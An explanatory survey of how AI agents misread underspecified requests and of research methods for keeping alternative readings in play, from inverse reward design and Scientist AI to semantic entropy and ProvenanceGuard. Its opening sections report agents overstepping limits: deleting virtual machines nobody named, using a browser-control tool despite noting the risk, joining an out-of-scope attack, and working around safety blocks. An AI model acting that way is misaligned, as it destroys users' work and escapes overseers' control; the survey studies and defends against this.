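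Sometimes the record from before an action shows that the agent saw a problem. While working on a website, Claude built a screenshot tool that could take control of the user's browser. It wrote that the user was in a video meeting and that it shouldn't interfere, but according to Anthropic it used the tool anyway. Its notes also contained a safer method that it hadn't looked up. Claude had noticed the risk but overlooked the alternative, so a reminder to consider the risk would have given it no new information.

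The Mythos 5 card also quotes METR, an independent evaluator, which tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR found that Mythos 5 generally outperformed an early version of its predecessor but still occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a more destructive error. A user authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a server), which the card calls machines 1, 2 and 3. The agent couldn't find their names in one namespace, a section of the system with its own set of names. Without asking, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved changes on machine 6 might be lost, and stopped after the user objected.

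The original machines might have been in another namespace, or someone might already have deleted them. The user might have given the wrong names, but that would be no reason to choose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead. The agent evidently noticed that the names were missing, because it replaced them. It is less clear whether it thought of looking elsewhere, because OpenAI published a summary from its monitoring system rather than the agent's reasoning.

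OpenAI attributes misbehavior in coding tasks mainly to models being too eager to finish and reading instructions too permissively, assuming that an action is allowed unless someone has explicitly and unambiguously prohibited it. This diagnosis draws on reasoning that the models wrote while working, which is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards. But it describes a broad pattern and may not fit every case. It would also fit an agent that considers the stricter reading and rejects it.

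In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that agents recognized the attack was outside the scope of their tasks and joined it anyway, so a failure to consider other interpretations of those tasks does not explain what they did.

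### From cases to rates

OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol with its predecessor, GPT-5.5, by having each model continue partly completed tasks from its own staff's use, starting from the same point. Another model simulated the results of their commands, and a monitor rated the severity of any misbehavior. Sol more often took level 3 actions, which a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, though OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored real internal use, so the simulation is less likely to have caused the difference. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence is partly responsible, and says that instructions emphasizing persistence can make the problem worse.

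OpenAI's later model, GPT-6 Astra, received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehavior as Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, according to its system card. OpenAI acknowledges that models may recognize they are being tested, which limits what can be concluded from such results. The flags also cover many kinds of misbehavior, so the drop doesn't show how much better Astra is at considering other readings of a request.

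Published rates are hard to compare even when they concern similar behavior. In the review of Mythos 5, Claude worked around a block in about 1% of uses. The Opus 5 card reports that fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions involved attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately. Anthropic calls this rate comparable to that of Mythos 5. A completion is a single response from the model, and one use can contain hundreds of them. If each use contained 100 completions and the agent worked around a block once in every 100 uses, the rate would be 1% per use but 0.01% per completion. The two figures may be consistent, although the reviews also defined the behavior differently.

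The review of Mythos 5 probably undercounts silent assumptions. Claude looked for unambiguous problems that seemed fixable, and for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. If an agent chooses one of three plausible branches without mentioning the others and happens to be right, the user has no reason to complain and a reviewer may see nothing wrong. The error becomes visible only when a similar guess fails.

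Public reports leave out even more. The number of serious accidents that become public is roughly

Reports = tasks × P(wrong reading) × P(serious damage | wrong reading) × P(report | serious damage)

Public accident reports alone don't show whether agents often make mostly harmless mistakes or make fewer but more dangerous ones. Suppose agents complete 10 million tasks and misread 1% of them, one in every 10,000 misreadings causes serious damage, and half of these accidents become public. This produces five reports. If agents instead misread 0.1% of the tasks and one in every 1,000 misreadings causes serious damage, there are still five reports.

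The damage also depends on the systems around the agent. Before the PocketOS accident, a user who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the route the agent used took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that route. If an agent made the same wrong guess now, PocketOS could undo the deletion, so fewer lost databases would not necessarily mean that agents had become better at interpreting their tasks.

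Incidents like these show that capable agents take destructive actions nobody requested, and that a small business can lose days of work even when it eventually recovers its data. But finding the cause usually takes a controlled comparison, such as those in UnderSpecBench, which builds its tasks from incidents of this kind. In the virtual machine case, researchers could keep the user's request the same and change only whether the agent can see the namespace that contains machines 1, 2 and 3.

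## Can a learner keep several candidate objectives in play?

Ordinary training produces an agent that acts on only one of the goals that fit its data. Researchers have tried several ways to keep the others available until there is evidence to choose between them.

Yoshua Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* makes the general case for keeping several hypotheses in play. Maximum likelihood, the usual way to train a predictor, searches for the weights that make the training data most probable. Like reinforcement learning, it does not train the network to represent more than one hypothesis when several score equally well, so the network can be confidently wrong wherever they disagree. Even unlimited observations can fit several causal explanations, and these can differ about the effect of an action nobody has tried.

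A single network can still express some uncertainty. If "the old branch" in a language model's training text sometimes means the least recently updated branch and sometimes the one that was replaced, the model can learn to give weight to both meanings. Bengio's argument applies to alternatives that the training data never distinguished, because a network that represents only one of them fits the data just as well.

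Bengio proposes keeping every hypothesis that is still plausible given the data, with more weight on those that have shorter descriptions. The learner then rejects an action a in a context c if it finds any hypothesis H for which

P(H and harm | a, c, data) > threshold

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 90% chance that a colleague has abandoned the branch `search-old` and a 10% chance that the colleague still needs it. A learner that keeps only the likelier hypothesis deletes the branch. If it instead keeps every hypothesis with a probability above 1%, the chance that the colleague still needs the branch is enough to stop it from deleting it.

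Because this rule tests hypotheses one at a time, its result depends on how finely the learner divides them. If the 10% is spread evenly over 20 reasons why the colleague might need the branch, each has a probability of 0.5%, and the rule allows the deletion. Bengio's later designs avoid this problem by adding up the probability of harm across all hypotheses.

The rule also fails if the learner has overlooked the correct hypothesis. Bengio considers this the most serious kind of error, since wrongly including a bad hypothesis only makes the learner too cautious. Sampling from the learner's beliefs won't reveal the omission, because the learner gives the missing hypothesis almost no probability. Bengio suggests sampling more widely than those beliefs justify, and making hypotheses translatable to and from natural language so that the learner could consider every theory people have written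 down and would miss only what humans also miss. Translation would help more with chemistry than with the branch, because perhaps nobody wrote down why the colleague stopped working on it.

### A stated reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply similar reasoning to the reward function that a designer writes. Designers usually have particular environments in mind and check that the reward produces good behavior there. The reward they choose is therefore good evidence of what they want in those environments and weaker evidence of what they want elsewhere. Inverse reward design assumes that

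P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behavior that the stated reward produces in training)

The number β represents how good the designer is at choosing rewards. If β is zero, the stated reward gives no information about the true reward. Multiplying this likelihood by a prior gives a probability for each possible true reward.

In the paper's example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt to grass. She doesn't think of lava, and her training environment contains none. Suppose the robot crosses eight squares of dirt there and reaches the target. If the true reward is a weighted sum of what the robot encounters, the true value of this behavior is

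8 × w(dirt) + 1 × w(target) + 0 × w(lava)

Changing the weight on lava from 0 to −100 doesn't change this value. It also doesn't affect how Alice's reward compares with the others she could have stated, because no reward would have sent the robot over lava in an environment without any. Her choice therefore gives the robot no information about lava, so its beliefs about lava remain the same as its prior.

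What the robot does next depends on how it plans. Suppose reaching the target is worth 20 points, each step costs 1, and the robot thinks a square of lava is equally likely to cost 10 points, make no difference or earn 10. It can take five steps, one of them on lava, or nine steps on dirt:

| | Five steps, one on lava | Nine steps on dirt |
|---|---|---|
| Lava costs 10 | 5 | 11 |
| Lava makes no difference | 15 | 11 |
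| Lava earns 10 | 25 | 11 |
| Average | 15 | 11 |
| Worst case | 5 | 11 |

A robot that takes Alice's reward literally treats lava as harmless and drives across it. A robot that maximizes the average reward across the candidate objectives does the same, because the possibilities that lava is good and that it is bad cancel out. Uncertainty changes the robot's behavior here only if the planner is averse to risk, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot choose the route with the highest worst-case reward.

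In the test grids, 5% of the squares were lava. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each square. A robot using the method still entered lava less often than one that followed the stated reward literally. All the methods did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that recognized only dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier could label lava as a target before the robot evaluated it.

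In another test, two sensors gave matching readings for every kind of terrain in training, but one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. A reward based on either sensor would have fit the training environment. The cautious robot went to the real target, where the two readings matched.

The same caution makes the robot avoid good surprises. If the unfamiliar square held a pot of gold, a worst-case planner would still go around it. If every route crossed enough unfamiliar terrain, the worst case for each could be lower than the value of staying put, which is zero, and the robot would never set out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got better results when they compared each route with the robot's average behavior in training instead of with staying put, because this gives the robot something familiar to fall back on. They expect the best reference point to vary by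 situation, and they consider asking the designer questions the more important remedy.

Inverse reward design also needs the true reward, or something close to it, among its candidates. If a robot describes terrain by its red, green and blue values and considers only weighted sums of them, probably none of its candidates captures what Alice wants. Exact calculation is impractical because the robot would have to work out the best behavior for every reward Alice might have stated. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated the calculation either by sampling a limited number of those rewards or by treating the stated reward as if it were a set of demonstrations by Alice and applying inverse reinforcement learning.

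A more recent method considers a much broader set of rewards. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start with an existing policy, called the reference policy, and assume that the true reward has a correlation of r with the stated one in the situations this policy visits. They then train an agent to do as well as possible under the worst reward that meets this condition. If both rewards are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, and the stated reward to have an average of 0, the agent's guaranteed improvement over that policy is

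r × E − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E²)

Here E is the agent's average stated reward, and χ² measures how much the agent's mix of situations and actions differs from that of the reference policy. With r = 0.6 and E = 1, the guarantee is +0.2 if χ² is 1.25 but −0.2 if χ² is 2. An agent that copies the reference policy has a guarantee of zero, so a cautious agent falls back on existing behavior rather than doing nothing.

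In five test environments, agents trained this way had better worst-case results than agents trained with an earlier method that also penalized departures from the reference policy. But someone has to choose r without seeing the true reward. The assumption also doesn't limit the true reward in situations the reference policy never visits, so the possible loss there is unbounded, and the guarantee covers only agents that avoid those situations.

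### Training predictors to disagree

In these methods, the designers choose the set of possible rewards in advance. DivDis, the method in Lee, Yao and Finn's *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), instead has a network generate its own candidates, though it works on classifiers rather than agents. Suppose every cow in a set of labeled photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A classifier could label every photograph correctly from either the animal or the ground.

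DivDis trains one network with several output layers, called heads, that each give their own answer. Every head must classify the labeled photographs correctly. The network also sees unlabeled photographs from the setting where people will use it, including some of cows on sand. Training pushes the heads to give statistically independent answers on the unlabeled photographs. A person then labels a few of those on which the heads differ most (one cow in the desert could be enough), and the method keeps the head that gets the most right.

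Lee and colleagues train the heads to be independent because two heads can disagree while relying on the same feature. One head could classify every unlabeled photograph by the ground, and another could give the opposite label, still using only the ground. To prevent this, they minimize mutual information, which measures how much one head's label reveals about the other's. If cows and camels are equally common, two heads that always disagree have a mutual information of 1 bit, the same as two heads that always agree. If all four combinations of animal and ground are equally common, a head that classifies by the animal and a head that classifies by the ground agree half the time, and their mutual information is zero.

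The clearest result comes from a set of bird photographs in which every labeled waterbird appears against water and every labeled landbird against land. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a classifier handled worst. DivDis reached 82.4% with two heads. A pair of independently trained networks reached 34.8%, and using labels to choose the better one raised this only to 36.0%. Both networks probably relied on the background, so choosing between them made little difference.

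The heads may also disagree about something irrelevant. If one relied on the ground and another on the brightness of the photograph, the labels would only help to choose the less bad of two wrong classifiers, though low accuracy on those labels would at least be a warning. On a collection of celebrity faces, DivDis reached only 55.0% accuracy on the worst group. An older method reached 81.1% when the researchers tuned it using group labels, but 40.6% when they used average accuracy instead. More heads can cover more possibilities. In a simple two-dimensional problem, 20 heads covered the full range of straight lines that fit the data, but photographs differ in far more ways.

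Lee and colleagues address the problem of irrelevant differences by using the unlabeled data to indicate which differences matter. If each animal always appears on the same kind of ground where people use the classifier, it makes no practical difference whether the classifier relies on the animal or the ground. This works only if the unlabeled data represent later use well. If a rare combination of animal and ground first appeared after deployment, training would not have pushed the heads to make different predictions about it.

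Stuart Armstrong and colleagues have developed a related approach called concept extrapolation. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines it as safely extending a concept, feature or goal from the narrow context in which it was defined to a more general one. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* turns this into a task much like the DivDis task. Its images show a smiling or unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. An algorithm should produce one classifier for the expression and another for the word, then ask a person about an image on which the two classifiers conflict.

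In the main test on agents, *CoinRun* reports that an agent built with an algorithm for concept extrapolation solved the problem of running past the coin. This is limited evidence that the method would work elsewhere, because researchers already knew which two goals could be confused in the CoinRun game. The algorithm is also hard to assess. An earlier post by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman announced that technology from Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, could find the ambiguities in a set of images. When a reader asked how it worked, the reply referred to general descriptions and promised the details in a later paper.

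### Looking for situations where the wrong goal fails

Training can also rule out a wrong goal without representing that goal, if it includes enough situations where the goal does badly. Minimax-regret training aims to do this even when such situations are rare, by judging an agent on the situations where its reward falls furthest below the best achievable.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* approximated this with an adversary, a program that keeps choosing levels where the agent's score seems to fall furthest below the highest possible score. In one game, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze. With standard training, the cheese had to be elsewhere in about 10% of levels before the mouse reliably learned to look for it, but with the adversary, 1% was enough. The best version of the adversary, which calculated the highest possible score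 in each level exactly, was robust in all three games at every nonzero share of atypical levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

In most problems nobody can calculate the highest possible score in a level, so the adversary has to estimate it, for example from the agent's best score so far in that level. Estimation failed in a game where the agent collects keys to open chests. Training levels usually had few keys and many chests, which rewarded collecting every key. In the rare levels with many keys and few chests, the agent seldom achieved a high score by chance. The adversary therefore relied on poor estimates, and one version of the method did worse than standard training.

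Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, propose an estimate of regret that identifies difficult levels better than earlier estimates. They aimed to improve performance in unfamiliar levels generally, so the result is only indirect evidence of whether agents learn the intended goal. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, found that this kind of training can also stall. Once an agent reaches the lowest achievable maximum regret, the adversary keeps choosing levels where the agent cannot improve, even if it could still improve in others. With their revised algorithm, the agent continues to learn in those other levels.

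The adversary must also be able to produce levels that separate the two goals. In the maze game, an adversary that could move the cheese prevented the failure even when every original level had the cheese in the corner. When no training level can separate the goals, changing the mix of levels does not help. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* shows that, in that case, a process that may return any capable agent that is optimal in training may return one with the wrong goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead tries to predict an agent's behavior in new environments from how it was trained. It uses more than 100 training pipelines and tests each agent in over 250 environments.

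Minimax-regret training also assumes that the reward is right in the rare levels. In the lava example, if Alice's reward gives lava a weight of zero, an adversary that adds lava to the training levels will teach the robot to cross it efficiently. Inverse reward design would leave the robot unsure about lava, but it would not teach the robot what Alice wants there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* leaves combining the two ideas, by treating the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels, to future work.

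### Scientist AI

The most ambitious proposal would weigh hypotheses about anything people can describe in words. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced the idea as Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals in it. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. In mid-2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues published a formal safety argument for Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

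The Predictor takes a statement, such as "it will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030", and estimates its probability given the training data. Before training, contextualization separates facts from claims. Measurements, proofs and program outputs go in as facts, while most other text goes in as a record that a particular source wrote it. To explain why someone wrote X, the system has to consider whether X is true, along with other possible causes. If many people repeat a falsehood, the best explanation may be that they are mistaken.

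Training must also never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. The Predictor may forecast what its answers will cause, but its training score depends only on how well it explains a fixed dataset.

Developers could use the Predictor as a guardrail for an agent. Its estimate of harm adds up what all the hypotheses predict, each in proportion to its probability:

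P(harm | action) = Σ P(hypothesis | data) × P(harm | hypothesis, action)

If there is a 10% chance that the colleague needs `search-old`, and deleting it would certainly do harm in that case, then deleting it has at least a 10% chance of doing harm, even if that 10% is divided among many possible reasons for needing it. Bengio and colleagues apply the same check to the Predictor's own answers. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds it.

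The safety argument concerns a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor whose errors add up to a harmful plan. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions,

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialized ones with any given training loss, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a billion. The theorem does not establish either number. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a 2025 talk, Bengio compared making such errors by chance to winning at Go with random moves. If one move in 100 is good and a game takes 100 moves, a random player succeeds with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰.

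Training can make a network far better at Go than a random player, though, so the argument depends on C staying small. Bengio and colleagues expect it to because nothing in the Predictor's training rewards harmful plans, whereas a Go program is rewarded for winning. This is plausible, but training could still make a dangerous pattern more common if the pattern happened to accompany something that is rewarded, and the theorem has to assume that this effect is limited.

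How well the Predictor recognizes harm matters more for an agent that may have missed the right interpretation. The guarantee is relative to the exact Bayesian probabilities, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether a finite dataset contains enough information for those probabilities to reflect the relevant dangers. The guarantee also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. No realistic system can calculate the exact probabilities, so the accuracy results describe what happens as data and computation grow without limit. In practice, Bengio and colleagues would rely on wide safety margins and on withholding answers when uncertainty is high. These measures help if the Predictor's uncertainty is visible, but not if the Predictor is confident because it has overlooked a hypothesis.

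The Predictor might also represent a danger internally without reporting it. In his talk, Bengio accepted that it could withhold knowledge, but argued that with enough data and computation its confident answers would be trustworthy. An agent could therefore be restricted to actions that the Predictor is confident have a low probability of harm. If the Predictor were unsure about most actions, however, this rule would block most of them, and the safety theorem sets no limit on how often this would happen. Bengio also said he could not completely rule out that the meaning of the Predictor's statements would drift from ordinary usage, and suggested testing for this.

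Bengio has become more confident in the approach. Goldman (2026) reported in January, in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that Bengio's research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin". But the 2026 safety argument specifies what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it, and much of the engineering remains. 80,000 Hours (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* that LawZero had raised about $35 million by May, while a model on the scale of the leading companies' would cost billions. Critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory, and think it may arrive too late to matter.

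LawZero plans to train small models from scratch with the new objective and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to fine-tune existing open models to behave more like the Predictor. This gives up the mathematical guarantees but could show sooner whether a model can become more honest without losing much of its ability.

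## How can other readings of a request be found before an agent acts?

Most methods for making a system consider several possible objectives change how developers train it. With an existing language model, a developer can instead look for other readings of each request as it arrives. The simplest way is to have the model respond several times and check whether the responses differ.

Suppose an agent drafts ten plans for "delete the old branch" without running any of them. Six plans delete `payments-2023`, three delete `search-old` and one deletes `release-4`. Entropy measures how spread out the plans are:

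H = −Σ p log₂ p = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.3 bits

The entropy would be zero if all ten plans deleted the same branch, and about 1.58 bits if the three branches were equally common. The harness could hold back any deletion when the entropy exceeds a threshold.

Plans that name a branch are easy to group, but two answers in ordinary prose can mean the same thing in different words. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning before measuring their spread. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and grouped two answers together if each implied the other. For example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy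 ranked a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy based on exact wording.

Grouping answers by meaning takes judgment. When the model gave both "1998" and "1 October 1998" as the launch date of a television service, the method treated them as different answers and so overestimated the uncertainty. The difference doesn't matter for most purposes, but someone planning an anniversary might care about the day.

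Programs are easier to compare because a computer can run them. *ClarifyGPT* (2023) samples several programs for a request, runs them all on the same generated inputs and groups them by output. Suppose the request is to remove duplicates from a list. Given [3, 1, 3], one program might return [3, 1], another might sort the result and return [1, 3], and a third might drop every repeated value and return [1]. ClarifyGPT would then use one program from each group to write a question for the user. If the only test input were [1, 2], all three programs would return [1, 2] and the request would look clear, so the method needs inputs on which the readings differ. An agent can compare commands this way only if it has a disposable copy of the environment to run them in.

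A model can give different answers to a request even when the request is clear. For example, if its answers to "Name an animal that lives in the desert" are spread evenly over eight animals, their entropy is 3 bits.

### When every sample agrees

The main weakness of these methods is semantic collapse, in which a model always gives the same reading and so has an entropy of zero, however ambiguous the request is. Sampling can also miss alternatives that the model gives only rarely. If a model gives one reading 90% of the time, there is a 59% chance that five samples will all show that reading, and it takes 22 samples to have a 90% chance of seeing another. If it gives that reading 99% of the time, it takes 230 samples.

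In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) measured how often this happens when models turn requests into database queries. One request was for the average rental price per day of films with each age rating. A model can average the films' daily prices, or divide the average price by the average rental period. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, the first method gives $2.00 and the second $1.50.

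Asking Claude Sonnet 5.5 once for other readings of a request found more of them than sampling five ordinary answers. The test used 55 requests that each had two readings. Across five samples per request, none of four models, including Sonnet and GPT-6 Sol, produced both readings for more than 14 requests. When the prompt asked Sonnet to state its assumptions and write queries for other readings, a single response contained both readings for 34 requests.

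When a model missed a reading of an open request, it still gave the correct result for that reading 72–94% of the time when asked for it specifically. Xu and colleagues conclude that most misses are failures to report a reading rather than failures to compute it. Some could still be failures to notice the reading, since a model that can compute it when asked may not have considered it on its own.

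Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, found that the problem affects many measures of uncertainty. They tested 16 measures on five models, scoring each by how well it picked out the responses a system should reject, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. All 16 did worse when the test included questions with a crucial detail removed as well as clear questions with one answer. Semantic entropy, for example, fell from 0.589 to 0.444. The models tended to look less uncertain about ambiguous questions than about clear questions they got wrong, because they settled on one reading and answered it consistently. The test did not include reasoning models, but Xu and colleagues' results suggest that newer models have a similar problem.

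Using several models helps only if they favor different readings. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) found that ambiguous software requirements increased disagreement both between models and among one model's own answers, and recommends treating large differences as a warning. However, all four models that Xu and colleagues tested averaged the films' daily prices. Xu and colleagues also checked 79 questions with two valid readings from BIRD, a database benchmark. On 17 of them, all four models gave the reading that BIRD marks wrong. For example, BIRD's answer key has one name for "Who is the tallest superhero?", but two heroes tie and every model returned both. Comparing the models would not have revealed the other reading of these 17 questions, so agreement between models is weak evidence that a request is clear.

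Changing the prompt can widen a model's search for other readings. In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 list animals that fit a set of clues. Asking for a "diverse and representative" set raised their measure of diversity from 0.46 to 0.57 for lists of ten, but only from 0.58 to 0.60 for lists of 30. Prompting a model to consider opposites, which helped in the number game, also pushes it away from its first idea. DivDis does something similar by training a classifier's heads to disagree.

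### Listing readings before answering them

Comparing answers can also hide readings that the model did consider. A question about the tallest building in the world could refer to the highest occupied floor or the highest tip, but if the same building has both, the answers agree. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) proves that the spread of answers matches the spread of readings if each reading has exactly one answer and no two readings share an answer. Suppose three readings have probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, and the last two lead to the same answer. The entropy is then 1.5 bits for the readings but only 1 bit for the answers.

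One method has a model write clarified versions of the request, group those that mean the same, and measure the spread of the groups, without answering any of them. Across three benchmarks, this method ranked an ambiguous request as more ambiguous than a clear one about 63% of the time, compared with 61% for methods that use answers. It also generated 4 to 26 times less text. Since guessing would give 50%, neither approach is reliable enough to decide alone whether an agent should proceed. An agent may also have less need to distinguish readings that lead to the same action, unless they lead to different actions at a later step.

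A related method, *Semantic Volume* (2025), has a model add concrete details to a question in different ways and measures how much the resulting versions differ in meaning. They differ more when the original question is ambiguous than when it is clear.

Xu and colleagues' method, Decide-Then-Answer, also answers the readings it finds. A model lists the readings of a request, rewrites each as a complete request, and answers each one separately. The user sees every distinct result. The method returned both readings for 63 percentage points more of the open requests than a system that gives a single answer. That comparison favors Decide-Then-Answer, because a single query cannot return two readings.

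A fairer baseline is to run an ordinary prompt three times and keep every reading it finds. Sonnet found both readings in 72 of 111 requests this way and in 78 with Decide-Then-Answer, while GPT-6 Sol found both in 60 and 62. Decide-Then-Answer helped more in avoiding incorrect queries on clear requests, where 94% of GPT-6 Sol's queries were correct, compared with 83% with three samples. The listing step still reported a choice in 10–14% of requests whose wording had already settled it.

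Developers can also train models to find other readings. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* rewards a model for covering the valid answers to ambiguous requests and for not inventing extra ones when a request is clear. The model learns to give each reading with its answer in a single response, although the training data contain only the answers.

### Choosing a question that separates the readings

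Once an agent has several candidate readings, it can look for the question that would best tell them apart. The standard measure is expected information gain, the average reduction in entropy that an answer would bring:

Expected gain = H(before) − Σ p(answer) × H(after that answer)

Suppose the user could want either `payments-2023` or `search-old` deleted, from either their own machine or the shared server. If the four combinations are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. Asking "On your own machine or on the server?" leaves two readings whatever the answer, so 1 bit of entropy remains and the information gain is 1 bit. Asking "Do you mean `search-old` on the server?" leaves one reading after a yes and three after a no. The remaining entropy averages ¼ × 0 + ¾ × log₂ 3, or about 1.19 bits, so the gain is about 0.81 bits.

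An agent that listed all four combinations in one question would gain the full 2 bits, but the user would have to read every option. Kobalczyk and colleagues therefore favor questions with few possible answers that divide the candidates evenly.

One method samples candidate solutions and candidate questions, then works out what the answer to each question would be if each solution were correct. The agent asks the question with the highest expected information gain, adds the user's answer to its requirements and repeats the process. In a version of Twenty Questions limited to ten questions about animals, the guessing model used 20 candidate animals to compare five questions. It ranked the right animal higher with this method than when it wrote only one question, or wrote five and chose one directly. The advantage was smaller for GPT-4o-mini than for the weaker GPT-3.5.

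Treating the 20 animals as equally likely worked much better than weighting them by the model's own probabilities, which were evidently a poor guide to what the other player had in mind. An agent that strongly prefers one reading of a request could make the same mistake if it used that preference to choose its questions.

Kobalczyk and colleagues also applied the method to 48 programming tasks, where each question was a test input and the answer was the correct output. After four questions, the model wrote correct programs more often than when it had chosen test inputs without calculating their value. The answers were always right because they came from running a reference program, whereas a real user might misunderstand a question or not know the answer.

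*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies the same principle to agents that use tools. It reports a 3.7% improvement in average success, with about 0.3 extra steps per task.

A question can be informative without being useful. If the agent asks whether the user wants to save storage or tidy the repository, the answer might rule out half of its readings without changing which branch it deletes. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) shows that a more general rule reduces to maximizing information gain when the agent values only the reduction in uncertainty and ignores both the task and the burden of asking.

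The calculation also covers only the readings the agent has listed. If the user means `release-4` and the agent asks them to choose between the other two branches, neither option is right. Adding "or something else?" would at least let the user say so.

### Tracing an action to its support

Another approach checks whether anything in the request or the agent's earlier observations supports the action the agent has chosen. ProvenanceGuard, a system built by She and colleagues, makes this check before the harness runs any tool that changes the environment. Provenance here means the record of where each part of an action came from.

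ProvenanceGuard first checks that the tool suits the agent's current step. It blocks the action if the user asked to request $30 from someone but the agent chose a tool for sending money. It then looks for the source of each value the agent gives the tool. An amount of $300 fails if the user said $30, but $1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at $850.

Deleting `search-old` would pass both checks, because the agent has the right tool and the branch appears in its listing. The last check is meant to catch this kind of unstated assumption. A language model receives the request, the tool descriptions and the history, but not the proposed action, and checks whether they support more than one action. If it finds that deleting `payments-2023` is equally well supported, ProvenanceGuard blocks the deletion of `search-old` so that the agent can ask the user. Hiding the proposed action makes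 the model less likely to invent a justification for it.

She and colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with a model that judged each action directly, and with a single prompt that covered all three checks. "Misaligned" here means that the agent acted on a misunderstanding or an unjustified assumption. These are averages over 11 models:

| Recorded runs | Direct judgment | Single prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
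|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench, 148 misaligned: missed | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| WorkBench, 62 misaligned: missed | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Agent-SafetyBench, 34 aligned: blocked | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| WorkBench, 326 successful: blocked | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

The large improvement on Agent-SafetyBench comes from cases that She and colleagues selected because the agent lacked necessary information, the problem the last check is meant to detect. The improvement was smaller on WorkBench, which has a wider mix of errors. With GPT-5, ProvenanceGuard missed more misaligned runs on WorkBench than direct judgment did (7.4% against 2.3%) but blocked far fewer successful ones (13.2% against 45.2%).

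The rate of needless blocking on Agent-SafetyBench is uncertain because it comes from only 34 runs. The difference between 10.9% and 14.5% is not statistically significant, but a sample this small could easily miss a real increase. Even a modest rate matters when most actions are fine. If 50 of every 1,000 runs are misaligned and the Agent-SafetyBench rates hold, ProvenanceGuard would stop 49 of the 50, along with about 138 of the 950 aligned runs.

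ProvenanceGuard also skips tools that only read, so it would not stop an agent from opening private records. It doesn't trace text the agent composes, such as the body of an email, and it relies on the agent's own plan when deciding whether a tool is relevant. In the tests, GPT-5 reconstructed these plans from the recorded actions, and errors in that step could have affected the results. The checks averaged 3.6 model calls and about one cent per case, compared with a third of a cent for direct judgment.

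### Showing the paths the agent did not take

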